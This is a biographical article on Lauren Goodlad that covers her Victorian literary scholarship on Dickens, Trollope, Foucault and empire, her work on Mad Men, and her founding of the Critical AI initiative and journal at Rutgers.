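# Lauren M. E. Goodlad: from Victorian literature to Critical AI

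## Education and career at Illinois and Rutgers

Lauren M. E. Goodlad is a literary scholar and Distinguished Professor at Rutgers University in New Jersey, where she teaches English and comparative literature. She became known for her work in Victorian studies, which covers the literature, history and culture of Britain in Queen Victoria's reign (1837 to 1901). She now also edits the journal *Critical AI* and chairs Critical AI @ Rutgers, an interdisciplinary initiative at the university. Both belong to critical AI studies, which uses the methods of the humanities and social sciences to examine AI's history, workings, ownership and effects. Much of the argument in that field concerns large language models (LLMs), statistical models that developers train on very large amounts of text to predict and generate language. Goodlad connects her Victorian scholarship to AI by looking for the early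 history of data-driven reasoning in Victorian fiction. The Institute for the Study of Global Racial Justice at Rutgers lists among her publications an essay on what the novelist George Eliot can teach about statistical modelling. Before turning to AI, Goodlad had also worked for a long time in critical theory, a body of philosophical and political thought that literary scholars use to study how texts and institutions carry power and meaning.

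Goodlad took a BS in industrial and labor relations at Cornell University, an MA in English at New York University and a PhD in English at Columbia University, according to her Rutgers University faculty profile, *Lauren M.E. Goodlad*. In an April 2013 profile in The Daily Illini, the student newspaper at the University of Illinois at Urbana-Champaign, she said that as an undergraduate she was sure she would be a writer, but found in graduate school that studying literature suited her better. Her first job after the doctorate was at the University of Washington. She moved to Illinois in 2000 and taught there until 2017.

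Her first book, on Victorian literature and the state, came out in 2003. She then had a project on Victorian liberal internationalism at the University of Illinois' Center for Advanced Study. The center described it in *Liberal Internationalism* as a study of Britain's encounters with India and Italy. She also co-edited the collection *Goth: Undead Subculture* (Duke University Press, 2007).

The goth volume was related to Goodlad's teaching. She had taught gothic and vampire fiction on and off since graduate school, and in 2013 she was teaching an undergraduate course called "The Serial Vampire". On Tuesdays the class discussed vampire stories written after *Dracula*, and on Thursdays it returned to Bram Stoker's 1897 novel, which it read over the whole semester. Each student finished by writing a new chapter of the novel. The Daily Illini noted that people often took her for a specialist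 in vampires, though she thought of herself as a Victorianist first. In her writing on television, she again paired a nineteenth-century text with its later popular descendants, read in instalments.

At Illinois, Goodlad was named Kathryn Paul Professorial Scholar, Provost Fellow for Undergraduate Education and University Scholar. The last award provided $10,000 a year for three years, which she could spend on travel, equipment, research assistants or books. The University of Illinois News Bureau's *Six U. of I. faculty members to be named University Scholars* quotes her nominating papers as claiming "international renown" for her, but such papers are written to praise. They are more useful on the range of her work, which they describe as covering cultural studies, political theory, postcolonial studies and the history of liberalism, imperialism and development. They also call her a campus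 leader in interdisciplinary humanities and cultural theory, based on an administrative job she held.

### Directing the Unit for Criticism

At Illinois, Goodlad directed the Unit for Criticism and Interpretive Theory, which the university founded in 1981 to promote the study of theory. The Unit runs seminars, lectures, conferences and writing groups for staff and graduate students from twenty-six departments in the humanities, social sciences and performing arts, according to the Critical Theory Consortium's *Unit for Criticism & Interpretive Theory*. Master's and doctoral students in participating departments can also earn a certificate in criticism and interpretive theory. The Unit's reputation outside Illinois came mostly from books that grew out of its conferences, above all *Marxism and the Interpretation of Culture* and *Cultural Studies*.

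Rutgers University gives Goodlad's directorship of the Unit for Criticism as 2008 to 2014. In her *Letter from the Director*, which the Unit published in fall 2009, she thanks colleagues for their support during her "interim term" and describes herself as in her first year as director. Michael Rothberg, who had run the Unit for the previous five years, had just stepped down to lead a new initiative in Holocaust, genocide and memory studies. The Rutgers dates therefore combine her interim term in 2008–9 with her directorship from 2009 to 2014.

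That letter also gives a good idea of the director's work, since most of it is a programme of events. A lecture series on modern critical theory opened with a visitor from Notre Dame on Kant, followed by one from Stanford on Nietzsche. The French philosopher Étienne Balibar was to speak on biopolitics in October. The Author's Roundtable, which had begun the year before, during her interim term, invited a writer to hear Illinois scholars from several disciplines respond to his or her new or forthcoming book. Members of the audience could read at least two chapters beforehand. For Frank Donoghue's *The Last Professors*, a book on the corporate university and the fate of the humanities, she arranged for a historian, the director of the campus humanities institute and a member of the GEO, the graduate employees' union, to respond. She expected that evening to matter for thinking about the future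 of the humanities "at Illinois and elsewhere".

The same letter relaunched Kritik, the Unit's blog, which mainly published responses to lectures. A colleague or student replied to the speaker in the room, and the written reply went online within days. Goodlad also asked for submissions at any time, had graduate students who had won travel grants write up their conference papers, and, in her spring 2010 letter, announced a series on the condition of higher education. Kritik was still publishing responses after her term ended. When the critic Jennifer Doyle lectured on sex, paranoia and the workplace in March 2017, it published the response by Dean (2017), *Jennifer Doyle*.

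In April 2012, three graduate students gave papers on a panel about technology, and the Unit posted a reply by Ted Underwood, Goodlad's colleague in the English department, as *Technology in Theory and Practice* (Underwood, 2012). Underwood thought it was an exciting moment to be discussing technology. He thanked Goodlad as the Unit's head, though two students, Mike Black and MC Anderson, had organised the panel. The event suggests that people around Goodlad were interested in technology, but it is little evidence that her own research, which was then on Victorian realism and television, had begun to turn towards it.

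### From a *Mad Men* essay to a book

Goodlad's work on *Mad Men*, the AMC television drama about a New York advertising agency in the 1960s, shows how she used the Unit. It began in August 2009, when she was reading *New York Times* columns about the series and was irritated by one that struck her as "not quite right". She wrote a short essay of her own for *The Chronicle of Higher Education*, a newspaper for academics, under the working title "Madmen Yourself".

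The title referred to the cartoon avatars, drawn in the style of the show, that her friends were posting on Facebook. She wanted to know why these politically progressive people in their thirties and forties identified with characters from their parents' generation. Her answer centred on the main character, the advertising executive Don Draper, whom she called an icon of "masculinity-in-crisis" for the present century. She argued that Draper makes selling look both alluring and tragic, and that viewers recognise a crisis of their own through that glamour. In a post on Kritik, also called *Madmen Yourself*, Goodlad announced the essay, acknowledged that early readers saw the show differently, and invited readers to tell her how they saw it.

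Six months later the Unit held a symposium, "Mad World: Sex, Politics, Style and the 1960s", which she organised with Robert Rushing, a scholar of Italian and comparative literature and the Unit's associate director. She believed it was the first major academic event on the series. Her *Mad World Opening Remarks* (2010) turned from Draper's appeal to the way the programme handles time. The first three seasons move slowly through the years from 1960 to 1963. Viewers know that the civil rights movement, feminism and the counterculture are coming, but season after season the 1960s they expect do not arrive. Goodlad argued that by waiting, the audience puts off, and so keeps alive, a longing for radical change that its own period has not satisfied.

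Speaking "as a Victorianist", Goodlad disagreed that *Mad Men* was the kind of nostalgic pastiche the Marxist critic Fredric Jameson had described, which borrows the look of the past for lack of historical understanding. The show's perfect period details seem to fit his description, but it reminded her of nineteenth-century novels published in monthly parts, in which characters' experience unfolds over time.

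After the symposium and before the book, the blog Kritik ran an essay on each episode of the fourth season of *Mad Men*, which began in the summer of 2010. The writers ranged from established professors at other universities to a lecturer and a graduate student at Illinois, and they were free to say what they liked. Some were also contributing to the planned volume. In *Why are scholars interested in the ‘Mad Men’ television show?*, an interview that summer with the University of Illinois News Bureau, Goodlad compared the audience's habits with those of Victorian readers, who also followed flawed characters over years and discussed them with friends. A post by one contributor, Todd McGowan, brought the blog and the forthcoming book to the attention of the *New York Times*, whose columns had first provoked Goodlad.

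The result was *Mad Men, Mad World* (Goodlad, Kaganovsky and Rushing, 2013), which she edited with Rushing and Lilya Kaganovsky, a scholar of Slavic literature and film, for Duke University Press. Its sixteen chapters are by historians, art historians and scholars of film and literature, and the book includes an interview with Phil Abraham, one of the show's directors. In their introduction, the editors ask why the show's version of the 1960s persuades so many people now, including those too young to remember the decade, rather than treating the series as an accurate record.

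Goodlad's own chapter, "The Mad Men in the Attic", compares Draper with Ferdinand Lopez, the adventurer in Anthony Trollope's novel *The Prime Minister*, serialised in 1875 and 1876. Nobody in the novel knows where Lopez comes from. He passes for a gentleman, and others suspect that he is a Jew, though Trollope never confirms it. Draper also lives under a false identity, and when a colleague asks about his childhood, he says to think of him as Moses, a baby in a basket. Goodlad places both men in a long line of realist stories about outsiders living among insiders, usually social climbers and often Jews or supposed Jews. In her account, such figures help readers absorb the shocks of a globalising capitalism. The stories vilify the outsider, yet the insiders turn out to share his exile.

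She conceded that it might seem "perverse" to compare Trollope's largely hostile portrait with a modern drama about postwar America, and her argument does rely heavily on a comparison between two characters whose creators treat them so differently. Her formal argument is stronger, partly because she limits it. She noted that serial publication does not by itself produce realism, since the Victorians also had penny dreadfuls and *The Sopranos* is closer to postmodern experiment. She claimed only that realism told in instalments can register historical change. Here she disagreed with Georg Lukács, the Hungarian Marxist who thought the European novel lost this power after the failed revolutions of 1848 and declined into describing people whom modern life had already beaten. Goodlad agreed that *Mad Men* resembles the fiction Lukács disliked, especially Flaubert's, but denied that such fiction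 is politically inert. She defended both Trollope and television with the argument that runs through her second book on Victorian fiction, which she was then finishing.

Parts of the chapter repeat her 2010 opening remarks almost word for word. Both include the observation that viewers of *Mad Men* learn to believe in feats of self-invention instead of social movements, along with the joke about Draper's nine lives. Her later additions were mostly the Victorian material.

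The collection also includes criticism of the series. Two chapters, by the historian Clarence Lang and the communication scholar Kent Ono, concern race, and Ono objects that the programme keeps its Black and Asian characters at the margins. Goodlad had made a similar point to the News Bureau in 2010, saying that these characters appear in important scenes but viewers never follow them home. She thought the show developed its female characters far more fully, with three leads whose private lives the audience comes to know well. A few months after the book was published, The Daily Illini reported that it had received positive reviews but did not name the reviewers. By then, the original essay had been included in the anthology *The McGraw Hill Reader*.

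Goodlad continued her work on television for a while. She wrote about the 2015 finale of *Mad Men* for the magazine *Public Books*, wrote an afterword for a journal issue called *Television for Victorianists*, and served as a juror for an International Emmy prize for scriptwriting.

### Rutgers

Goodlad left Illinois for Rutgers in 2017. There she has been associate chair of the English department and has served on the executive committee for graduate studies and the board of the Rutgers British Studies Center. She is a faculty affiliate of the Center for Cultural Analysis, the Rutgers Center for Cognitive Science and the British Studies Center, and she sits on the university's AI Advisory Council. She has also chaired a forum on history and literature at the Modern Language Association, the main North American body for scholars of language and literature.

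Goodlad still studies nineteenth-century literature. In December 2020 she co-edited *What Is and Isn't Changing*, a special issue of the literary history journal *MLQ*. Her current book project is provisionally titled *Genres that Matter: The Ontological Work of Nineteenth-Century Fiction*. According to Rutgers University, she follows the conventions of Victorian genres as they move into other periods, countries and media, starting from *Wuthering Heights*, Trollope's Barchester novels and the creation of Sherlock Holmes. She traces a line from Victorian fiction to the HBO drama *Big Love* and locates the advent of data-driven artificial intelligence in late-Victorian detective stories.

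## Two books on Victorian fiction, government and empire

### Victorian Literature and the Victorian State (2003)

In her first book, Goodlad took issue with how literary critics were using the French philosopher Michel Foucault. In *Discipline and Punish* (1975), Foucault described how prisons, schools and hospitals shape people by watching and examining them. His best-known example was the Panopticon, a prison designed by the English reformer Jeremy Bentham so that a guard in a central tower could see into every cell. Prisoners could never tell whether the guard was looking, so they learned to police themselves. In the 1980s and 1990s, critics found the same kind of power at work in Victorian novels. In her *Introduction* to a 2016 journal issue on realism, Goodlad later gave the example of D. A. Miller, who argued in *The Novel and the Police* (1988) that Dickens, Trollope and Wilkie Collins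 brought this power into the seemingly private world of the home.

In *Beyond the panopticon* (2003), an article that shares its title with the book's opening chapter, Goodlad argued that Foucault's history of discipline suits continental Europe better than Britain, with its liberal disdain for state interference. The book supports this with figures from the historian David Roberts, which the Victorian Web (2004), a scholarly website on the period, reproduces. The entire British civil service numbered 21,300 in 1832, while its French counterpart numbered just under a million in 1846. The fourteen years between those dates can hardly explain a gap of more than forty to one. Even in 1914 Britain had only about 280,000 civil servants. Most Britons preferred local control, voluntary work and self-help, and they disliked centralising measures such as the Poor Law of 1834 and the Public Health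 Act of 1848. Goodlad noted that the British state, though small, was very good at keeping order at home and exploiting its colonies.

Goodlad found Foucault's later work on governmentality more useful. Governmentality was his term for how the state and others guide people's conduct without direct force. She drew especially on his idea of pastorship, which comes from the image of a shepherd looking after a flock. She used it to describe how a society governs its citizens, both inside and outside the formal institutions of the state. Poor-law officials, clergymen and charity visitors could all act as pastors in this sense.

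Goodlad explained the change in Foucault's thinking historically. He wrote *Discipline and Punish* in the mid-1970s, with Marxism and the welfare state in mind. By the early 1980s he saw free-market ideas returning, including what Goodlad called "neo-Victorian" beliefs in free trade and self-help. She concluded that his essays from this later period were more useful for studying the Victorians themselves. But Foucault saw a crucial break between classical liberalism and neoliberalism, as Martin and Waring (2018) note in *Realising governmentality*, so ideas he developed to explain neoliberalism may not suit the Victorians. In *Is There a Pastor in the House?* (2003), an article version of her chapter on sanitary reform, Goodlad pointed out that Foucault never completed a revised model and said she was not offering an orthodox Foucauldian reading. She was also writing several years before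 his full lectures on the subject came out in English.

The "character" in the book's subtitle is the Victorian moral idea of a person's inner strength and individuality, which effort and good influence could build up. Goodlad calls the idea "antimaterialist" because it based people's worth on something other than wealth or status. It was difficult for liberals, who wanted freedom from interference (negative liberty) but also wanted people to improve themselves and one another (positive liberty). Building character required someone to help, yet the British liked to think they needed no help. Flint (2004), in *Recent Studies in the Nineteenth Century*, treats the tension between the two kinds of liberty as central to the book.

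In her chapter on the New Poor Law of 1834, Goodlad argues that the law harmed the character of the poor, which its supporters had expected it to strengthen. The law tried to confine relief for people fit to work to the workhouse, where conditions were harsh enough to put off anyone with an alternative. Goodlad argues that its impersonal tests taught people to see themselves as competitors for material status. In a passage that George P. Landow quotes in his review for the Victorian Web, she calls the law "the chief legislative means" of spreading *homo economicus*, the calculating individual of economic theory. That is a lot to attribute to one statute, and the novels by Frances Trollope and Dickens that she discusses are good evidence of what the law's critics feared but weaker evidence of how poor people came to think.

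#### Sanitary reform and *Bleak House*

The chapter on sanitary reform examines the same problem in public health. In 1842 Edwin Chadwick, secretary to the Poor Law Commission, published a report on the filth of working-class districts that shocked Victorian readers. *The Dual Work of ‘Wastes’ in Chadwick’s Sanitary Report* explains that he thought filth caused disease and that much of both could be prevented. But drains and clean water required organisation on a scale that no household could manage.

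Dickens was an enthusiastic supporter of sanitary reform. In his 1851 preface to *Oliver Twist*, he wrote that it must "precede all other Social Reforms" and prepare the way even for education and religion. Goodlad warns against reading this as a call for a strong state. She thinks Dickens wanted the results of state action without the officials, and she finds evidence in *Bleak House* (1852–53).

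*Bleak House* contains one of Dickens's most famous slums, Tom-all-Alone's, but no character is able to clean it up. The Court of Chancery only makes things worse. Mrs Jellyby neglects her own children for a charitable project in Africa, and Mrs Pardiggle marches into poor people's homes to lecture them. Goodlad calls Dickens's treatment of these women an "anti-feminist assault". In her account, Dickens feared that women who took up public work would become like "administrative machinery" themselves, and that the home would then stop being a refuge from it. The novel has no good reformer to contrast with them, although real ones existed, such as Thomas Southwood Smith, a physician and sanitary campaigner.

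*Bleak House* has one well-run institution, the household of the Bagnets, an old soldier's family who thrive on order and method. Goodlad argues that British society needed these qualities, but that Dickens could accept them only in a homely and personal form. He wanted a power that was "rational but unbureaucratic, personal but omnipresent". Since no such power existed, he idealised women in the home instead.

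Goodlad's reading explains why Dickens distrusts the kind of order in public life that he admires in the Bagnets' kitchen. It also explains Mrs Pardiggle, though a sceptic might say she is there simply because a comic novelist has more use for bad philanthropists than for good ones. Landow found Goodlad convincing on the contradictions within Dickens's novels and between the novels and his journalism.

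#### Class, later chapters and reviews

In the rest of *Victorian Literature and the Victorian State*, Goodlad gives more attention to class. She argues that the mid-Victorian middle classes left national leadership to an upper-class elite in exchange for a free hand in business and local affairs. Men from the public schools, Oxford and Cambridge then used institutional reform, helped by the ideal of the gentleman, to take away what foothold the middle classes had in the state. Her main literary example is the early career of Anthony Trollope, who worked for the Post Office. Further chapters cover education in Dickens's *Our Mutual Friend* and the arguments over organised charity and state welfare in the time of H. G. Wells and the social reformer Beatrice Webb. The epilogue is called "Social Security".

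Reviewers liked *Victorian Literature and the Victorian State*. Flint praised its range beyond fiction and found it more coherent than another new study of Victorian liberalism, by David Wayne Thomas. Nicholas Birns, in *Studies in the Novel*, ranked it among the century's most important contributions so far to the study of the Victorian novel. Janice Carlisle was a little cooler in *Dickens Quarterly*, calling the readings "frequently persuasive". The comments by Birns and Carlisle come from extracts that booksellers print with the book, and publishers choose such extracts for their praise.

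Landow and Flint raised no objections of their own, but they disagreed about what Goodlad meant by liberalism. Landow defined it as the belief that the best government governs least, and compared it to modern libertarianism. Flint wrote that Goodlad rejected such a narrow economic definition. The book supports Flint's reading, because most of its chapters are about Victorian liberals' need for pastors, which they would not have had if they had wanted only to be left alone.

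### The Victorian Geopolitical Aesthetic (2015)

Goodlad's second monograph moved from government at home to the empire. She worked towards it through a co-edited journal issue on Victorian internationalism in 2007, an article on Trollope's "foreign policy" in 2009 and a 2010 position paper, *Cosmopolitanism's Actually Existing Beyond; Toward a Victorian Geopolitical Aesthetic*. Scholars of the Victorian period had become interested in cosmopolitanism, the idea of belonging to a world beyond one's own nation, and had mostly treated it as a question of ethics. Goodlad wanted to combine their work with the Marxist tradition of Georg Lukács, Raymond Williams and Fredric Jameson, who explained literary form through economic history.

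Her title adapts that of Jameson's *The Geopolitical Aesthetic* (1992), a book about how film indirectly represents a world economy that nobody can see as a whole. *Realism's Reach* (Mathieson, 2018) describes how Goodlad moved the idea from recent cinema to the nineteenth-century novel. She uses "the geopolitical aesthetic" to mean the way realist fiction takes its form from empire and global capital.

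This put her at odds with Jameson, although she also drew on his work. He had argued that colonialism moved an important part of the economy out of sight of people in the imperial capital, and that modernist writers developed new styles in response. He associated the realist novel with an earlier, national stage of capitalism. Goodlad objected that this leaves out "the centuries of imperialism before the late nineteenth century". Trollope and George Eliot were already living in a global economy, so they already faced the problem that Jameson attributed only to the modernists.

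The other main term in the book is sovereignty. It usually means supreme authority over a territory, but Goodlad uses it at several scales, from the rule of an empire down to a person's command of their own life. According to the literary scholar Jeffrey Cox, she drew on Carl Schmitt, the German jurist who defined the sovereign as whoever decides when the normal rules no longer apply. She was most interested in sovereignty that fails. In his 2018 essay *Empire*, Will Glovinsky singles out her work on "heirloom" sovereignty, authority that seems to pass down naturally with a family or a place. She follows its collapse from Trollope's Barsetshire novels to the adultery stories of Flaubert and Eliot.

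#### Liberal ideals against empire

In *The Victorian Geopolitical Aesthetic* (2015), Goodlad argues that Victorian liberals had much less to be confident about than critics had often assumed. Those critics had treated realism as the art of a confident liberal middle class. Early in the period, liberals could think of the empire as a network of free trade and celebrate it as liberal. This became harder after the Indian rebellion of 1857, when the Crown took direct control of British India. In 1876 Benjamin Disraeli's Conservative government gave Queen Victoria the title Empress of India. Goodlad calls the result a "neo-feudal imperialism that only Tories could warmly embrace".

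Liberals therefore had to separate their ideals from the conservative vision of empire and deal with inequalities of power that liberalism itself had helped to create, despite its claim to be universal. Goodlad traces realism's experiments to this conflict. Novelists without a settled account of Britain's place in the world had to look for forms that could represent the change.

Her reading of Trollope's *The Eustace Diamonds*, from the early 1870s, shows how this works in a novel that looks domestic. Lizzie Eustace, a young widow, refuses to give up a diamond necklace that her late husband's family claims as an heirloom. She becomes engaged to Lord Fawn, a timid Liberal peer with a junior post at the India Office. Fawn quarrels with Lucy Morris, his family's governess, over the Sawab of Mygawb, an Indian prince with a claim before the British government.

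Goodlad's article on the novel, *The Trollopian Geopolitical Aesthetic* (2010), came out five years before the book and treats the Sawab as more than the running joke most readers take him for. She calls him a "non-character" because people argue about him but he has no life of his own in the story. He marks what she calls the novel's "geopolitical unconscious", meaning the empire that Trollope's characters depend on but rarely think about. The phrase adapts Jameson's "political unconscious". The quarrel between Lucy and Fawn brings the ethics of liberal imperialism into the drawing room. Fawn belongs to the party of liberty, but his job is to defend British rule over people who have no say in it.

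Lizzie represents the conservative side of the conflict. She lies, schemes and constantly performs. Goodlad compares her to Disraeli, whom Trollope distrusted and whose Jewish ethnicity he linked to a "conjuring" power over mass politics and imperial spectacle. His ideal was a "pellucid" style that readers could see straight through, but Lizzie brings a more artificial language into the novel. Goodlad takes this as a sign that Trollope's realism was reaching its limits. She does not excuse his prejudice, but she argues that he made Lizzie more interesting than a racial scapegoat.

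The evidence is stronger for Fawn and the Sawab than for Lizzie. Trollope put an India minister and an Indian prince into the plot, while the link between Lizzie and Disraeli depends on their similar manner. The novel is also an unusual choice for a general theory, since Goodlad says Trollope seems to have deliberately avoided writing about South Asia. The theory therefore depends on the other chapters too. In one, she contrasts Trollope's very English *The Warden* with his travel books on the West Indies, America, Australia and South Africa, and calls the pair a "two-part foreign policy". She connects Collins's *Armadale* with Atlantic slavery and reads his *The Moonstone* as a study of imperial sovereignty. Further chapters pair Eliot's *Romola* with Flaubert's *Madame Bovary* and examine E. M. Forster's "queer internationalism". The book ends with *Mad Men* and the coda.

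#### Reviews and objections

*The Victorian Geopolitical Aesthetic* also had admiring reviews. In *Victorian Studies*, Robert Aguirre called it "a complete rethinking of the realist tradition", according to the extracts printed with the book. Ruth Livesey, also quoted in the 2017 paperback, welcomed it as a corrective when Victorianists seemed to be splitting into those who studied the past for its own sake and those who studied it for the sake of the present. Mathieson found the argument persuasive and thought the *Mad Men* chapter handled serial form better than most comparisons between television and Victorian fiction.

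Mathieson's one reservation was that the chapter could have said more about the contemporary world. Goodlad's aim partly answers this. She was working with the *longue durée*, the historian Fernand Braudel's term for history measured in centuries, and later described her approach as a theory of "recurrent seriality". She wanted to show that similar forms return at similar moments in the history of capitalism, and she could do this by comparing the 1870s and the 1960s without a full account of the 2010s. But she also asked whether the Victorian forms still resonate today, and Mathieson's criticism remains valid on that question.

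Glovinsky called Goodlad's readings persuasive and credited her with finding empire in the central structures of the novel, where many earlier critics had looked only at its edges, but he questioned her method. He asked whether critics should keep searching novels for a picture of the whole global system. Most Victorians never went to the colonies and knew the empire through their families. Dickens sent two sons to India and two to Australia, and Trollope's eldest went to New South Wales to raise sheep. Glovinsky wanted critics to pay more attention to these relationships and the feelings involved. Goodlad already does some of this. Her chapters on adultery and on Forster are about intimate life, and the Sawab matters in *The Eustace Diamonds* because he causes a quarrel in a household. Still, she reads such scenes for what they reveal about empire and capital. Glovinsky would study the feelings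 for their own sake, which is compatible with her argument.

### "The Way We Historicize Now"

The coda's title echoes both Trollope's novel *The Way We Live Now* and "The Way We Read Now", a 2009 issue of the journal *Representations*. In that issue, Stephen Best and Sharon Marcus proposed surface reading, attending to what is plainly there in a text. They were reacting against the "hermeneutics of suspicion", the habit of reading a text for what it hides. Miller's search for policing in the Victorian home is a good example.

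Distant reading challenged critics' usual practice in a different way. It is the study of literature through patterns across many texts, often by computer, instead of close attention to one. The literary historian Franco Moretti introduced the term in a 2000 essay, which Goodlad cited in her 2010 position paper. Nobody can read more than a fraction of the novels ever published, and Moretti argued that scholars of world literature should stop relying on a few famous ones. He first proposed building on other scholars' readings, and computers became central to the method later.

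Goodlad also objected to suspicious reading, which she thought had led critics to dismiss realism as a tool of middle-class ideology, but she did not want to give up historical interpretation. In the coda she called for criticism that would illuminate "the concrete conditions from which our aspirations spring", a phrase Mathieson quotes with approval. A critic can describe the surface of *The Eustace Diamonds*, or count its words along with those of a thousand other novels, without explaining why an Indian prince is in it. Goodlad thought that explaining this required both close reading and a history of the empire. Aguirre noticed that she was defending close reading when it was under challenge.

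She returned to the subject in the 2016 *Introduction* to a journal issue, which grew out of a reading group and symposium that the Unit for Criticism held in 2014. The participants included Safiya Noble, who later wrote *Algorithms of Oppression*, a study of bias in search engines. Goodlad objected to Moretti's model of world literature, in which realism looks like a self-sufficient product of London and Paris. She and her contributors wanted to show that writers in Egypt, India and Africa had made their own realisms. Her disagreement with Moretti was about literary history and did not depend on his use of computers.

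In a footnote she went further, and associated "surface", "distant" and "descriptive" methods alike with object-oriented philosophies, in which human beings are not the centre of everything, and with the French sociologist Bruno Latour, who described people and things alike as actors in networks. The grouping works better for descriptive reading, which has clear links to Latour, than for distant reading, since a scholar can count words across thousands of novels without holding any view about whether objects are actors. Goodlad's objections at this stage were mostly to the philosophy and the literary history that came with the new methods, and she said little about the statistics. She returned to distant reading in a 2020 essay, in connection with AI.

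## How the Critical AI initiative and journal were built

### From detective fiction to data

Goodlad came to AI partly through distant reading. In 2020 she published "A Study in Distant Reading" in *MLQ*, an essay on the long history of genre "in the Age of AI". *Ontologies of Datafication*, the University of Virginia Library's announcement of a talk she gave there, lists the essay among her work on subjects close to AI. The essay's title recalls *A Study in Scarlet* (1887), the first Sherlock Holmes novel. Franco Moretti had also used detective stories to try out his method, in a 2000 essay in the same journal that compared Arthur Conan Doyle's use of clues with that of his forgotten rivals.

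In *A Genealogy of Distant Reading*, Underwood (2017) traced distant reading to a conversation between literary studies and social science that began decades before the internet and had little to do with computers. He credited Raymond Williams, among others, with starting it. Goodlad had drawn on Williams's Marxist criticism for her second book. This history makes it harder to treat distant reading as a break with historical criticism, as she had tended to do in 2016.

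The Rutgers Center for Cognitive Science's *Lauren Goodlad* lists the "advent of data-driven machine learning in the invention of Sherlock Holmes" among her interests. Conan Doyle's stories lend the idea some support. In *A Study in Scarlet*, Holmes says that crimes resemble one another so closely that anyone who knows the details of a thousand ought to be able to solve the next. Machine learning is similar in that developers fit a model to many past cases and then apply it to a new one. But Holmes finishes by explaining who did what and why, and a model can make a good prediction without such an explanation. The comparison is between two ways of reasoning and does not make Conan Doyle a technical ancestor of AI.

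*Genres that Matter*, Goodlad's book project tracing Victorian genres into later media, covers Holmes and David Peace's *Red Riding Quartet*, a series of crime novels set in Yorkshire. Rutgers University lists excerpts from the project in *New Literary History*, *Victorian Literature and Culture* and two essay collections. By August 2026, however, Goodlad described her current book as *The Lifecycle of Writing Subjects*, which is about the future of human writing.

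The Institute for the Study of Global Racial Justice also lists the essay "Victorian 'artificial intelligence': Or what George Eliot teaches us about statistical modelling". Eliot suits the subject because her narrator remarks in the prelude to *Middlemarch* that if women were all equally incompetent, science could settle their place in society with certainty, and adds that they vary much more than people imagine. In April 2023, Goodlad spoke on the panel "Victorian 'Artificial Intelligence': A Call to Arms" with two other scholars of the Victorian period, Sophia Hsu and Pamela Gilbert. Anand Sarwate, an electrical engineer, moderated.

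When an interviewer for University of California Press' *Putting Humanities in the Loop* (2026) asked why a Victorianist was studying AI, Goodlad first replied, "why not?" She then pointed out that the nineteenth century produced the statistical measurement of people, along with pseudo-sciences that claimed to rank their intelligence. It also had speculative bubbles, exploited factory workers, and monopolies in railways, oil and steel that governments eventually curbed. She sees counterparts to all of these in today's AI industry, and thinks Victorianists are used to working across disciplines.

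This is a stronger argument for studying the AI business than for studying the technology. Reading Trollope teaches a good deal about financial bubbles, but not how a language model works. Goodlad addressed this gap by working with computer scientists.

### Galton and linear regression

In a late 2023 interview for the Rutgers School of Arts and Sciences' *Humanities professor leads interdisciplinary effort*, Goodlad made the partly correct claim that linear regression, which readers might think of as "bell curve thinking", originated with Francis Galton, the Victorian scientist who coined the word "eugenics".

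Galton discovered what statisticians now call regression toward the mean. In 1886 he published a study of the heights of 928 adult children and their parents. He scaled up the women's heights to make them comparable with the men's, then took the average for each pair of parents. The overall average was a little over 68 inches. Taking it as exactly 68 for simplicity, parents who averaged 71 inches had children who averaged about 70. Parents who averaged 65 inches had children who averaged about 66. In both cases the children were only two-thirds as far from the average as their parents were:

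child's expected height = 68 + ⅔ × (parents' average height − 68)

This is the equation of a straight line, and the term "regression" for fitting such lines comes from Galton's work. Very tall parents usually owe some of their height to circumstances that their children do not share, and no force was pulling families towards the average. Galton also found the effect in reverse, since children three inches above the average had parents only about one inch above it.

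Adrien-Marie Legendre published the usual method for fitting the line, least squares, in 1805, in a work on the orbits of comets, and Carl Friedrich Gauss published his own account in 1809. The best-fitting line under this method is the one with the smallest sum of squared errors. A line that misses two points by 1 and 3 has a total of 1 + 9 = 10, while a line that misses both by 2 has a total of 4 + 4 = 8, so the second line fits better. Udny Yule combined least squares with Galton's regression in 1897. The bell curve, which is also older than Galton, describes how one quantity, such as height, is spread around its average, while regression predicts one quantity from another.

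Goodlad was therefore right about the name and about an important statistical idea, but Galton was not the first to fit lines to data. This weakens the connection she draws between modern AI and eugenics. Galton measured families to study heredity, but Legendre's procedure came from his work on comets. Training a language model is closer to that procedure than to Galton's discovery, because developers adjust the model's numbers to reduce its prediction errors.

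The history of correlation provides better evidence for the connection. Galton introduced correlation, a measure of how closely two quantities vary together, in 1888. Raley and Rhee (2023), in *Critical AI*, their introduction to a special issue of *American Literature*, cite Wendy Chun's 2021 work on correlation and eugenics as one of the field's sharpest interventions. To establish that a present-day system ranks people unfairly, researchers have to examine its data and how people use it, because this history cannot show that.

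### From a working group to a public programme

Critical AI @ Rutgers began as a working group at the university's Center for Cultural Analysis. The School of Arts and Sciences dates it to 2018, the year after Goodlad arrived from Illinois. The Center for Cultural Analysis and the Rutgers Center for Cognitive Science jointly ran the initiative's first public series in February and March 2021. All the events were free and online.

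The Rutgers Center for Cognitive Science's *Critical AI* programme opened with Meredith Whittaker, a co-founder of the AI Now Institute who had helped lead labour organising at Google. She argued that people who wanted justice had to go beyond the "ethics" that technology companies sponsored and confront concentrated power. Michele Gilman, a law professor, spoke on how automated decisions can shut poor people out of jobs and housing. Sabelo Mhlambi, a computer scientist working on African languages, discussed AI ethics with a philosopher and a computer scientist from Rutgers. Safiya Noble, who had taken part in Goodlad's 2014 symposium on realism at Illinois, joined a panel with the anthropologist Dwaipayan Banerjee and the philosopher Lily Hu.

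Goodlad was neither a speaker nor a moderator in the published programme. The moderators were colleagues from computing, law, English, communication and art. Six of the nine invited speakers later joined the journal's boards, which shows her work as an organiser more clearly than the programme does.

Goodlad next organised a series of workshops on the ethics of data curation, the work of choosing, documenting and looking after the data that developers use to train AI. She ran them with Katherine Bode, a literary historian who works with large datasets, and the artist Baden Pailthorpe, both at the Australian National University. The National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH), a US federal agency, and Rutgers Global paid for them. The workshops met from October 2021 to May 2022, usually at 5.30 in the evening in New Jersey, which was the next morning in Canberra.

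At the first meeting, Bode and the Rutgers computer scientist Matthew Stone led a discussion of the "stochastic parrots" paper. Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and colleagues had published it earlier in 2021, using the phrase for language models that produce likely sequences of words without understanding them. Bender spoke in March 2022. Other meetings covered data journalism, the ownership of data and the low-paid workers behind automated systems. Goodlad and the anthropologist Caroline Schuster led one on "Reward is Enough", in which AI researchers proposed that a system could develop general intelligence by learning to maximise a reward.

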